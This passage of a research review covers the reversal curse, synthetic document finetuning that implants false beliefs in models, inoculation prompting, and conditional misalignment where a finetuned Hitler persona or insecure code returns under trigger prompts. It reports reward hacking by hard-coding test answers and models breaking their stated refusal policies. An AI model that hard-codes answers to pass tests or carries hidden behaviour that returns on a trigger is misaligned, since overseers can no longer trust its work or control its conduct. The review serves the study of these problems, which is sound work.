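so the score of A after B stays where it started, however long the training lasts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a version of this for simplified one-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and attributes the curse to this asymmetry in the weights.

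A real network shares its weights between contexts, so an update for one direction could in principle help the other. To explain why it doesn't, Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may change the model's representation of Daphne Barrington to include information about the film. Adding information about her to the film's representation would also be useful, but the gradient depends only on the current prediction, which doesn't need that change.

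The reversal curse is consistent with probability theory, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings and a model can give them unrelated probabilities. It is still a failure, because people often state a fact in both directions, and a model that had learned this pattern would give the second string a higher probability after reading the first.

Two other papers attribute the reversal curse to how models store and retrieve facts. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues that transformers fail to bind what they learn about an entity into a single concept, so their representations of it are inconsistent and entangled with those of other entities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) attributes the curse to a bias in how models recall facts. Both explanations are compatible with the argument from the loss, since they help explain why the shared weights don't supply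 the link that the loss leaves out.

### Word order or a missing concept?

A model that cannot infer "B is the son of A" from "A is the father of B" might not understand that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, distinguished this explanation from one based on word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. The text gave both statements for most families, but only one, such as "A is the father of B", for 500 test families.

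The models were trained on statements of the form "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires them to infer the inverse relation, but A still comes before B, as in training. Under suitable conditions, the models answered more than 95 per cent of such questions correctly. "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, because the text states the answer, but B now comes first, and accuracy peaked at around 50 per cent. The models did better on facts they had to infer than on facts they had read, so the main problem can't be that they lack the concept of an inverse relation.

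Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap between the two orders. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"). Zhu and colleagues mostly ran each condition once and used sentences built from templates. They didn't measure the gap in a model pretrained on ordinary text, so they identified the cause clearly only in small models.

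The models also needed many examples before they could apply inverse relations to new names in a prompt. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2 got 6 per cent of these inferences right at first, 38 per cent after training on 30,000 families and 99 per cent after 50,000.

### Models that fill in blanks

If left-to-right prediction causes the reversal curse, models that aren't trained only that way should show it less. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, correctly answered about 80 per cent of questions on a reversal task where Llama answered none.

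Masked diffusion models are trained to restore randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and they write by filling in a fully blank text step by step. The usual explanation for why the reversal curse affects them less is that training sometimes turns "A is B" into "___ is B", so the model learns to predict A from B.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out a gap in this explanation. The reverse question has the form "B is ___", with the blank after B instead of before it. Practice with the first arrangement need not help with the second. In a one-layer model, they show that the contribution of token B at position j to the score of A at a blank in position i is

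α_ij × Y_AB

The attention weight α_ij sets how much position j contributes to the prediction for the blank, and Y_AB measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A. Current models usually encode position in a way that affects α_ij but not Y_AB. Training on "___ is B" raises Y_AB, and the model then uses the same, larger value to fill in "B is ___".

The blank must also attend to B in its new position. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated, with an average correlation of at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens in typical settings. Their proof relies on a statistical assumption they call an idealization. Experiments on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, were consistent with the theory but don't show that the same mechanism explains everything in deeper networks.

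### Remedies

Putting each fact into the training data in both orders works, as it did with the jobs. Lampinen and colleagues automated this by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences from the training documents. A model finetuned on the enlarged dataset did about as well on the invented celebrities as one given the facts in its prompt.

The drawback is that the benefit doesn't extend to other facts. Berglund and colleagues included a third group of 30 facts that the model saw in both orders, but this didn't help it reverse any others. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found that enlarging one dataset in this way didn't measurably improve results on a second dataset that had not been enlarged. Finetuning alone does sometimes enable a model to reverse a fact that belongs to a wider body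 of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, apply the remedy to the whole corpus by training on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. A reversed sentence might read "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". This order makes the model predict the name from the title. They argue that a larger corpus alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order however much text there is.

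A 2026 method avoids stating the reverse fact at all. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add sentences that say almost nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A simplified table for one married couple shows why this might help. Each entry is the strength of the link from the name in the question to the name in the answer:

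| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The bottom-left entry is the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and the diagonal entries come from the identity sentences. No training sentence specifies x, the link from Bob back to Alice. Gradient descent in such networks tends toward a small nuclear norm, and so toward repeated patterns. The same tendency can lead a model to infer that someone who lives in Paris speaks French. For this table the norm is √((1 − x)² + 4) when x is at most 1, which is smallest at x = 1, so training fills in the missing link. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries are 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0. The table leaves out the words "husband" and "wife", which the model uses to choose between the two names.

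The plain version failed in practice. Ma and colleagues got results from a Llama model with a billion weights only after rewriting the identity sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They also included "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of the original fact. The model then answered about half the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none when it trained on the facts alone. Its accuracy approached 100 per cent when names were one token long, but was only 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. It also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

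Written reasoning can help without changing how the model stores a fact. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory in writing before answering. On questions that combined two facts, the trained model sometimes did as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It still couldn't reverse a fact directly, but it could propose a name, recall what it knew about that person and check whether the description fitted. It did well above chance this way, but its checks were unreliable, so it remained well below a model with the facts in its prompt.

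Recent models still show the effect on ordinary knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when given the preceding text. Without written reasoning, they still failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when asked in both directions and in different wordings. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, but not when the models could choose from a list of answers. With reasoning, the models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

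### One fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions may still not have a single, flexible piece of knowledge. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-token training with two masking methods, which hide words and train the model to restore them. Next-token training left reversal accuracy near zero. On the invented celebrities, the masking methods reached 86 per cent with BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, and 45 per cent with Gemma 3, which predicts from left to right.

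They then changed the training so that it never hid A, the name the reverse question would ask for, and the model never had to restore it. Reversal accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they tried this. To answer the reverse question, the model had to practise producing A, not just read the words on both sides of a blank.

To learn what the successful models had stored, the researchers compared their internal activity when answering the forward and reverse questions. The two patterns were far apart. If the models had a general operation for reversing facts, the difference between the two patterns should be distinctive. But in Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish these differences from those between unrelated facts, and in BERT, it couldn't distinguish them from those between facts about the same person. Both results are consistent with models that store "A is B" and "B is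 A" separately, though they don't rule out a nonlinear connection between the two.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence from changing a fact directly in a diffusion model's weights. An edit aimed at forward questions activated on reverse ones at a rate of only about 0.08, and the paper concludes that reversal needs a separate association. This suggests that the two directions share only a limited amount in a large model, though it doesn't contradict Jeon and colleagues, who analysed training rather than editing.

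### From facts to rules

The third experiment in *The Reversal Curse* is the closest to a test of rules. Berglund and colleagues finetuned Llama models on instructions that paired a question with an answer. One version put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>") and the other put it last ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). Each dataset contained 1,100 pairs, and for 1,000 of them the models also saw the question followed by the right answer. On the remaining 100, the models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time if the question had come first. If it had come last, they did so less than 7 per cent of the time, probably by luck.

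A prohibition often puts the action before the situation, which is the order that failed. An example is "Never state a dose when a user asks how much ibuprofen to take." In a conversation, the situation comes first and the model then has to choose the action. The sentence trains the model to predict the situation from the action, which may help when somebody asks "When must you never state a dose?" but do little when somebody asks for a dose. "When a user asks how much ibuprofen to take, the assistant declines" puts the situation first, as does any demonstration, since the request always comes before the refusal.

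This step from facts to rules is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have finetuned a model on prohibitions in the two orders and then counted violations. The effect may also be weaker for rules. The tests that models failed required them to produce a particular name or answer, whereas an assistant chooses between giving information and declining, both of which it already does often. That is closer to a multiple-choice question, and Calderon and colleagues found that models did no worse on reverse questions in that format.

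There is also little evidence on whether models can use the contrapositive of a statement they were trained on. For example, "If a reply comes from this assistant, it contains no dose" implies that a reply with a dose comes from someone else. Berglund and colleagues list logical implications among the relations that still need testing, but their example infers "Not X implies not Y" from "X implies Y", which is a fallacy. The contrapositive is "Not Y implies not X". *Large Language Models as an Indirect Reasoner* (2024) prompts models to use contrapositives, for instance to infer from "If the weather is fine, Bob drives to work" and "Bob doesn't drive to work" that the weather isn't fine. But the rules there are in the prompt, where models could already reverse facts easily. Lampinen and colleagues finetuned models on syllogisms, some of which could include statements like "No X are Y". Performance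 was above chance but well below that of a model with the statements in its prompt, and their main result doesn't separate the types of syllogism.

Exclusive statements such as "Only pharmacists give doses" also imply a prohibition, because an assistant that isn't a pharmacist must not give them. The celebrity experiment provides some indirect evidence that models can miss this implication. Each description fitted exactly one person, so a model that understood this should have given every other name a lower probability after the description. But the model gave a random name about the same probability as the right one, so learning who directed the film had apparently not taught it that nobody else did.

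Deployed models often break rules that they can state. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and then sent them such requests. Llama 3.3's stated policy was to refuse without exception in 36 of the categories, but its replies matched this only 21 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's o4-mini stated the same policy for 20 categories and followed it 78 per cent of the time. Most of the requests were reworded versions of a smaller set, and rewording alone cut Llama's refusal rate from 56 per cent to 19. Word order in the training text is only one possible cause of such a gap between stated rules and behaviour, and Mittal didn't examine how the models had learned their rules.

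Researchers could test this directly with little compute by finetuning one copy of a model on dosing rules that begin with the user's request, another on the same rules with the request at the end, and a third on both. They could then check whether each copy can state the rule and how many doses its replies contain. Until then, developers who rely on written rules have good reason to include both orders, especially since rewording a rule many times doesn't help with reversal if every version keeps the same order.

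## Training on text marked as false or unwanted

Models often learn the content of text labeled as false or unwanted, even though they can read the label. Developers often have text they don't want a model to imitate, such as articles with errors or old chats in which an assistant stated a drug dose. If they delete it, the model also loses whatever else it could have learned from it. Keeping the text with a label seems a reasonable compromise, because a person who reads "the following is false" usually doesn't believe what follows.

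### Implanting false claims

The best evidence comes from experiments that try to make models believe falsehoods. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers choose a claim, have one language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and finetune another model on those documents with the ordinary next-token loss. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, usually one at a time.

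For each claim, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then proposed types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), thought of ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag that didn't count towards the loss. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

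The claims had four levels of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The second level covered false but conceivable events from before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, sounded right but conflicted with technical knowledge. Blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

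Slocum and colleagues define belief by three properties that they can measure:

- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the claim under pressure. The researchers told it that its finetuning had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that asserted the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns.
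- **Internal representation.** A linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classifies the claim as true.

By these tests, the method worked well for most claims but not for the blatant ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A stricter probe, trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths across many topics, still detected most of the false claims, but it missed all those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

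Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard to attribute beliefs to a language model or to tell role-play from sincere answers. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this by prompting an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. The model stopped pretending when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the finetuned models mostly kept asserting their claims, so they were doing more than role-playing, whether or not their state counts as belief.

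### Documents that open with a warning

Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The long version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

Both versions weakened belief in the blatant claims and had little or no effect on the rest. When the researchers asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and correctly identified the document as false. Making the warning more conspicuous didn't help, even when it included the phrase "a fake document from Makebelievistan". Moving the material into chats, with the warning at the start of the user's question or the assistant's reply, didn't help either.

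Other signs of falsity made just as little difference. Before finetuning, Llama rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, but it still learned from them. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning before using the method on that model, and the training didn't weaken the implanted beliefs.

One kind of label worked, a system prompt that listed the claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers put it at the start of training chats in which the assistant talked as though the claims were true. When they tested the model without the system prompt, it didn't believe any of the claims, however plausible. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document. It stopped models from believing the blatantly false claims and made them less likely to prefer the false story when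 they saw it beside the true one, but they still believed the plausible claims.

### What the loss on each token suggests

Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend makes gradient updates change a part of the model that handles role-play, and not the part that produces sincere answers. They consider this explanation likely but don't test it directly. The loss on individual tokens is a simpler explanation for at least some of the results.

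Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Professional bakers set the oven to 450°F". The gradient on the score of "450" is its probability minus one, so the gradient's size depends on how well the model could already predict "450". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Text before the sentence | Probability of "450" | Loss (nats) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.02 | 3.91 | −0.98 |
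| A warning that the document is false | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| An instruction to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A general warning that something false is coming doesn't include the claim itself, so the model still has to learn the number, and the update is almost as large as it is without the warning. When the prompt already contains the claim, the model can copy the number and has little left to learn.

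The warning is the same in every document, so it soon stops contributing to the gradient. The data also does little to teach the model to restrict the claim to documents with a warning. The model would need examples without a warning in which cakes bake at 350°F, and probably few of the web pages mentioned oven temperatures. The reliability tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues did affect learning, but their training data had shown which tag went with correct definitions.

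This account doesn't easily explain the result with the long warning. That warning also described the false story, so it should have made "450" easy to predict further down, yet the model still learned the plausible claims. Perhaps it learned them from the warning itself, if that text counted towards the loss. Or perhaps only a system prompt raises the probability enough, since chat models have been trained far more to follow system prompts than headings on documents. The successful prompt also combined a list of claims with an instruction to pretend, and testing each part separately would show which was responsible.

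### Examples that training penalises

Adding a warning to false text doesn't stop the loss from falling as the model makes the false words more probable. Preference training instead makes the mark part of the loss. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token r reverses the usual update. With a step size of 1, the score of r falls by 1 − p_r, and the score of every other token j rises by p_j. Unlike the pressure on a missing token in ordinary training, this direct penalty is strongest when the token is already improbable, so developers have to restrain it.

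Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, does this by comparing a preferred reply y_w with a rejected reply y_l to the same request:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))])

Here π is the reply's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss depends only on how much the preferred reply's probability has risen relative to the rejected reply's, and the updates shrink once it has risen enough. If the probability of a refusal halves while the probability of a reply giving a dose falls by nine tenths, the loss improves even though the assistant refuses less often. The probability that both replies lost goes to replies that weren't in the data.

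Penalising a string can also teach the model that string. A 2023 experiment tested this on Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, using random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Preference training taught the model not to produce 2,560 of these passwords after the prefix "regular". Further training taught it to produce 95 per cent of them after the prefix "reverse". The remaining 128 had appeared in training only as rejected examples.

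After "reverse", the model also became slightly better than chance at those 128. At the best point in training, it gave their tokens a probability of 4.3 per cent, about 13 per cent above the chance level of 3.8 per cent. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as probable as by chance, but still very unlikely. The result was statistically significant across eight runs, but it held only for some models and required freezing half the network, so it shows that such leakage is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

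Most jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's restrictions, extract information that the model learned in pretraining. That information includes doses, so a rejected reply that contains one adds little risk. The risk is greater when the rejected example contains something the model couldn't have learned elsewhere, such as a password or an unpublished security flaw.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

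Inoculation prompting is similar to the instruction to pretend, but it applies to a model's behaviour. The developer keeps examples of bad behaviour in the training data but adds an instruction requesting that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups working at the same time published the idea under the same title.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with the answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

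They also tested the method on models finetuned to write insecure code. Such models can develop emergent misalignment, the same kind of broad misbehaviour that Jose and Stastny saw after reward hacking. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example largely prevented the broad misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop the model from learning the narrow fault itself. They finetuned Qwen 2 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model hard-coded less in later tests without those instructions. With two of the four instructions, it solved more problems correctly than before finetuning, although the finetuning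 data contained no correct solutions. It had probably learned syntax and instruction-following from the bad programs. The wording could matter a lot. In a test of whether models agree with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured how much protection inoculation gives. They finetuned a small Qwen model on malicious advice and had another model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without inoculation and 31.6 when each example carried one of three inoculation prompts. When neutral or random sentences replaced those prompts, the score stayed at 95 per cent or more of its level without inoculation. A single fixed prompt gave nearly complete protection but also blocked a harmless trait in the same data, writing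 in capitals. Inoculation also did little to remove a trait the model already had, which limits its use against anything learned in pretraining.

### Does a lower loss explain inoculation?

Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This is the same argument as for "450" in the cake example. Several results support it. Against insecure code, prompts that described the fault worked, but a similar prompt that said only that the model wrote code for users did not. In another test, they first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly telling the model to speak Spanish. A matching prompt for "Alice", who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

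Wichers and colleagues measured how often each instruction produced the fault before finetuning. Instructions that produced it more often generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. None of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model hard-code answers, but they still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that such prompts often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour in tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because the model rejects harmful requests.

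These failures contradict the loss account less directly than they seem to. If an instruction raised the probability of a bad reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss on that reply would fall by 6.9 nats, but a researcher who sampled a hundred replies would probably see no change.

Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered the loss from 3.703 nats per token to 3.358, which makes the average token about 1.4 times as probable, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. These averages cover every word of the reply, so they don't show how much the loss fell on the words that express the trait. Adding an "evil" vector to the model's internal activity during training also protected the model, even at strengths that raised the loss, so not every form of protection requires a lower loss. Predictability therefore plausibly explains part of why inoculation works,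 but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

### The behaviour remains available

Inoculation often leaves the bad behaviour in the model, and the prompt used in training can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced that rate to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs. Putting the instruction back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100 per cent.

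The name also returned under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt but shares most of its words. The model had apparently tied the behaviour to the wording more than to the request. Results varied greatly between runs, and a different inoculation prompt was much safer, because the persona returned only under close variants of it. Still, a developer can't assume that a prohibition in the system prompt will suppress an inoculated behaviour.

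The problem was smaller when the training replies came from the model itself. After finetuning on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent after finetuning on another model's answers. With two other models, the less probable the training replies were, the more misaligned the model became under the trigger prompts. This also fits the loss account, because improbable replies require larger changes to the weights.

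A model can even tie bad behaviour to a cue that nobody intended as a mark. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. But when one of those questions mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers to it were misaligned.

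### Marks with a narrower meaning

One response is to give the model examples of good behaviour under prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and negated instructions. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on three models with about 30 billion weights each. The bad behaviour still returned when a user typed the exact inoculation prompt, with 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned where the comparison was informative.

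Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first taught the model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait and changing only the numbers that represent the token. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment. After that, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time. The method failed for flattery and harassment. Attackers with the model's weights could also recover much of the behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of removing it.

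A token can also get its meaning from documents. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens of text about AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" context and behave well elsewhere. They then finetuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine. Outside quarantine, it gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model finetuned with the same system prompt but not trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, and the results didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights. Prompts similar to those used in the finetuning also brought back some of the misbehaviour.

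In Jose and Stastny's experiment, by contrast, documents that approved of reward hacking did not stop it from leading to broader misbehaviour. One difference is that O'Brien and colleagues' finetuning prompts named the context their documents had described. That link may have allowed the documents to affect the later training, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### When the mark limits what the model learns

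| Experiment | Bad content | Mark | Result without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, documents | False claims | Warning at the top | Belief fell only for blatant claims |
| Slocum and colleagues, chats | False claims | System prompt listing them and asking for pretence | No belief |
| Password experiment | Random strings | Penalty in the loss | Slightly better than chance at producing them |
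| Tan and colleagues | Insecure code | Instruction to be evil | Insecure code, but little broader misbehaviour |
| Wichers and colleagues | Hard-coded programs | Request for hard-coding | Less hard-coding |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Risky advice | Token explained in earlier documents | Less risky advice |

The ineffective warnings also came before the content, so the position of the mark can't explain these differences. The marks that worked best, such as "Pretend that this is true" and "write code that only passes this test", made the content the expected response to a request, and a model can learn to associate the content with that request. When a text is only labelled "This document is false", the model still has to learn to predict it. Penalties reduce the behaviour directly but may leave a trace of what they penalised.

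A heading such as "this reply breaks our rules" is therefore poor protection for a developer training on chats that contain doses. Inoculation would also suit the dosing rule badly. It works best for faults that users don't ask for, such as hard-coded tests, because the request for the fault then disappears when training ends. The natural inoculation prompt for a dose is "Tell the user exactly how much to take", and a user who asks how much ibuprofen to take gives the model nearly the same prompt. It is safer to rewrite the replies without the doses, or to use the originals as rejected examples alongside good refusals and check that refusals become more frequent.

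## Tests of trained models: negation, impossibility and improbability

Researchers can also test what a trained model has learned from ordinary text. These tests need no retraining, so they cover much larger and newer models than the experiments that edit the training data. The tests most relevant to prohibitions measure whether a model can distinguish what cannot happen from what rarely happens, and whether it acts on the word "not".

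### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

To check that people recognise the four kinds of event in their phrases, Hu and colleagues first asked 149 people in *Shades of Zero* to label the phrases as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. People agreed with the researchers 96 per cent of the time on probable events, 83 per cent on inconceivable ones (such as "baking a cake inside a sigh"), 63 per cent on impossible ones and 55 per cent on improbable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can therefore tell impossible events from inconceivable ones without thinking that either kind is likelier.

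The researchers then measured the average surprisal of each ending's tokens in five models, ranging from a GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a Llama 3 with 70 billion. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. In every model, the average rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events. Word frequency can't explain this, because inconceivable endings like "yesterday" are more common in text than the others. A program that looked up matching word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four kinds of event, so the neural models had learned more than which phrases occur.

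Hu and colleagues also tested ten versions of OLMo-7B saved at different points in training. The gap between improbable and impossible events appeared last. This gap matters most for learning from absence, because only impossible events are ruled out.

### When the topic misleads

These averages make the models look more reliable than they are. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models that had been through pretraining only, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. An easy pair is "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and the same sentence with "stamp". In the hardest pairs, the possible sentence ended in a word unrelated to the topic and the impossible one in a related word:

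- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

A model passes a pair if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. On the hardest pairs, every model tested passed half the time or less, which is no better than guessing. The result was the same in English and Mandarin.

A model can fail this test even if it has learned that brakes don't issue parking tickets. Suppose that "brake" is 50 times as common as "explorer" in text about cars, and that the model makes an object 20 times less likely than a person after "given a parking ticket by the". If the two effects multiply, "brake" is 2.5 times as likely as "explorer". These numbers are invented, but Michaelov and colleagues confirmed with a regression that relatedness to the context, typicality and word frequency each affected the results.

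Larger models did no better on the hardest pairs. In the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion weights, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training, and the larger models if anything got worse. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose. The test is narrow, though, because every impossible sentence has an object doing something only a living being could do. It is also small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin.

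Relatedness also works against the dosing rule, because hardly any reply to a question about how much ibuprofen to take is closer to the topic than one that contains a dose.

### Reading the distinction inside the model

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in the models' internal activity instead of their output. They gave a model two sentences that differ only in kind, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and one about baking it in a freezer. At the full stop that ends each sentence, they recorded the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, r(x), and subtracted one list from the other. Averaging over n such pairs gives a difference vector:

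v = (1/n) Σ_i [r(x_i⁺) − r(x_i⁻)]

For example, x_i⁺ could be the probable sentence in pair i and x_i⁻ the impossible one. Subtraction removes most of what the two sentences share, such as the topic of cakes, and averaging removes much of what is specific to each pair. The result should be the direction in which probable sentences differ from impossible ones. To classify a new pair, the researchers took the dot product of each sentence's activity with this vector and labeled the sentence with the higher result as the probable one.

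They built the vectors from the phrases in *Shades of Zero* and tested them on three other sets of sentences, which included new kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors classified the sentences at least as well as string probability did, and sometimes far better. This was also true of pairs designed to mislead, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler" in place of "microscope". In smaller models the vectors were less reliable, and string probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

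The misleading pairs come from the same 2021 study of human readers as the parking ticket example. Lepori and colleagues classify a microscope that funds research as inconceivable, whereas Michaelov and colleagues call such events impossible. On these pairs, the vectors therefore succeed at a distinction that models learn early. OLMo-2-7B first learned to distinguish inconceivable events from all others, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. The same order appeared from a model's early layers to its later ones, and from small models to large ones.

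Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how people classify events. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with the predicted share of people who would call each event possible.

| Event | People | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
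| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

String probability hardly distinguishes cleaning a cloud from staying awake for five days, but the vectors do. The researchers fitted both sets of predictions to people's answers in the same way, but the vectors had some advantage because they supplied three numbers for each sentence and string probability supplied only one. The results show that the model contains the information needed to make the distinction. It is less certain that the model uses this information when it generates text, although in preliminary tests the researchers could steer a model's text with the vectors.

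### Coincidence or principle

A model may learn that something never happens without learning whether a rule prevents it. For example, a set of chats might mention neither doses nor pets, even though a rule forbids only mentioning doses.

Psychologists have studied a similar distinction in general statements. Aeroplanes have wings because they are aeroplanes, but they only tend to have passengers. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, asked 84 people to rate 208 such statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and still scored 2.6 with "Because they are airplanes" in front of it. The same addition lowered the score for having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The two sentences have the same grammar, so some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn the difference by association.

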